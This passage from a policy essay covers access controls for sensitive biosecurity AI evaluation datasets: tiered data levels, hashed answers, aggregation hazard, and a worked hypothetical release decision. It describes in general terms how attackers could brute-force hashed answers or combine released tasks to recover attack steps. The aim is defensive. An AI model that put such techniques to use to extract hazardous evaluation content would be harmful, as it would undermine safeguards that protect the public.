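Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that developers might use to train biological AI models. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The levels above it depend on how much the data could help a model gain dangerous abilities, and the controls become stricter at each one:

| Level | Access control |
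|---|---|
| 0 | None, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Managed access, with logs and rate limits |
| 2 | Accreditation of each user's identity |
| 3 | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they bring their code to the data and only checked outputs leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records.

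As written, the proposal covers newly created pathogen data, so it would not apply to a set of test questions, and Bloomfield and colleagues call its levels preliminary. The system of levels would still suit a task collection. Background questions could be at level 0, tasks about particular steps at level 2 or 3, and an ordered outline with detailed results at level 4.

An evaluator using a trusted research environment would upload a model and leave with its scores. This works well for downloadable models, but a company may refuse to upload an unreleased one. If the evaluator sends the questions to the company's servers instead, the company will see every question. A contract can require the company to delete them, but the evaluator can't easily verify that it has.

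Bloomfield and colleagues also want rules that leave little room for local judgement, neutral reviewers, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They point out that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request. A team could also set itself a deadline for answering requests. If requests still went unanswered, the team would know that its access system had become a ban in practice.

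### Hashing the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions and hiding only the answers. Experts write questions and pass each answer through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back. An organizer then sends each expert the others' questions, keeps only those on which the experts' hashed answers agree, and publishes them with the hashes. To test a model, an evaluator hashes its answers and checks whether they match the published hashes, without needing an answer key.

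The method works only for questions with one exact answer. If the right answer is "cardamom", then "cardamom pods" produces a different hash and counts as wrong. This rules out most of the open-ended tasks that evaluators find informative.

An attacker can also guess answers and check them against the hashes. Bricman slows this down by choosing a hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. But a question with four options would still take at most four minutes, and 3,000 such questions would take at most 12,000 minutes, or a little over eight days. For an open question, a capable model can suggest the 20 most likely answers, and checking them takes 20 minutes. A match also confirms that the model was right, so an attacker can use the hashes to check a downloaded model's advice. Bricman accepts that this has some value to an attacker and aims only to make it less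 attractive than other sources.

The questions stay readable, so anyone can see which topics the experts chose, which steps the set covers and any order the wording reveals. Bricman warns that the questions could draw attention to dangerous topics, and that seeing that the answers are hidden might motivate people to uncover them.

Bricman considers adding many less sensitive questions as false leads. But if only 10% of the questions are high-stakes, a model could score 90% while getting every high-stakes question wrong. Encrypting the questions as well would protect them, but then evaluators couldn't read them to check a model's answers. Hashing is therefore useful mainly when the answers are the dangerous part and the questions are already common knowledge.

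### Whether anyone reviews the whole set

None of these schemes tests what an attacker could learn from a whole collection but not from its items separately, though some partly address the problem.

| Scheme | What its users assess or hide | Effect on the collection as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Li and colleagues) | Each question, the choice of topics and export controls | Some topics stay out, but nobody tests the approved questions in combination |
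| Three tiers (Frontier Model Forum) | The type of information | Private datasets stay private by default, whether or not they are dangerous |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | The completeness of a report | Developers state the number of tasks but don't assess their combined hazard |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | All materials and results, by hazard category | Pooling hides which model is weak in which category |
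| Data levels (Bloomfield and colleagues) | The type of data and possibly its quantity | Monitoring can flag unusual combinations |
| Hashmarks (Bricman) | The answers | All the questions remain readable |

The Frontier Model Forum's default of keeping whole datasets private would stop most aggregation hazard from reaching the public. But it applies to harmless collections as well as dangerous ones, so it burdens teams whose tasks would not help anyone do harm.

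Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that future rules could depend partly on the quantity of data. Such rules would account for the fact that more data can be more dangerous, but the number of tasks is an unreliable guide. A team therefore also has to do its own review, which should cover exactly what it plans to release and everything it has released before, since an attacker can combine the two.

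### What secrecy costs

When a developer keeps a test private, outsiders have to trust its account of the results. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set a threshold of a fivefold improvement over a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but didn't state whether scores could exceed 100%, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant. Publishing the range of possible scores would hardly have helped an attacker. Ho and Berg conclude that concern about hazardous information explains only part of what companies leave out, and note that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities.

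Private tests are also hard to compare. Apart from a few public benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, evaluators rarely know how one company's model does on another company's test. They might therefore miss that a model with a short, reassuring report is as capable as one whose developer tested it thoroughly and found cause for concern.

Secrecy also duplicates work. If five developers each built a private equivalent of WMDP at the same cost, together they would spend over $1 million and have five collections to protect instead of one. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch a mistake the first missed, but nobody can compare the collections if they are all secret.

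Evaluators outside the large companies are hurt most, since they may have neither the money to build a collection nor the contacts to join a trusted network. Requiring secure systems can make this worse. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared research environment because small laboratories could not afford their own.

### A decision on 3,000 tasks

Suppose an independent team has 3,000 machine-written tasks in one sensitive domain: 1,800 background questions, 900 tasks about the eight steps of an attack, and 300 troubleshooting problems for the hardest steps. The team also has reference answers, scoring code, an ordered outline, six models' results on every task, and 8,000 discarded proposals. It wants to publish the collection, and a university laboratory has asked for a copy. All the numbers are invented.

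The team first checks how many tasks it needs by repeating its past safety decisions with random halves of the 900 step tasks. Every decision stays the same, so it deletes 450 of them. It keeps all 300 troubleshooting problems because the margins of error on those are already wide. The collection now has 2,550 tasks.

The team picks 500 background questions to publish that match the topics and proportions of a standard textbook. It does not publish a random sample of the whole collection, because even a small one can reveal most of the steps.

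The team then tests the selection on nine specialists who have never seen the collection. All have internet access and the best downloadable model, and each tries to list the steps of the attack in order. Three receive nothing else, three also receive the 500 background questions, and three also receive the 750 step and troubleshooting tasks in shuffled order. Because the lists could be dangerous, the specialists work on a secure system, and the team keeps only the number of correct steps. The first two groups find four of the eight steps on average, and the last group finds seven.

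With three people per group, only a large difference means much. The result is still enough to make the restricted tasks look hazardous, and it gives no sign that the background questions help. The team decides as follows:

| Material | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report with the number of tasks, scoring method, thresholds and average scores | The public | Outsiders can judge the test without seeing hazardous tasks |
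| 500 background questions with answers | The public | They added nothing measurable to what the specialists could already do |
| The other 1,300 background questions | Nobody outside the team for now | Developers could train their models on them, which would spoil future tests |
| 750 step and troubleshooting tasks | The university laboratory, through the team's own system | It can test models and take away total scores without holding a copy |
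| Threat model and ordered outline | A government AI safety institute, on site | It can check that the tests match the threat and attest to this in the report |
| Results for each model on each task | The institute, plus each developer for its own model | A full table would show an attacker which model to ask |
| Discarded proposals | Nobody | The team deletes all but 60, which it keeps offline for six months to check its background questions |

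The laboratory reasonably complains that it can't read the restricted tasks, so it can't tell whether a model failed because a task was faulty. The team lets two of the laboratory's researchers inspect a sample of 50 tasks on site, all from the same step, and publishes the number of faults they find.

The team should revise this arrangement if the facts change. If a better downloadable model lets specialists find seven steps without any tasks, keeping the questions secret would protect very little, and the team could give the laboratory a copy. The team would still restrict the checked answers and detailed results, which a new model doesn't automatically make public. If specialists with the 500 background questions had found six steps, the team would have needed to identify the questions responsible before publishing any of them. A federally funded university in the team's position would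 also need its lawyers to consider the July 2026 policy's sentence on information that compromises national security.

If the restricted tasks leaked, the team should stop relying on them as a test, tell the institute and the affected developers, and avoid publicly confirming which circulating copy is genuine. It should keep protecting the outline and the results, because whoever has the tasks would find those especially useful.

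The most urgent change would come if a developer were about to release the weights of a model that did well on the 300 troubleshooting problems. The team should then send that model's detailed results to the developer and the institute at once, while the developer can still withhold the weights.
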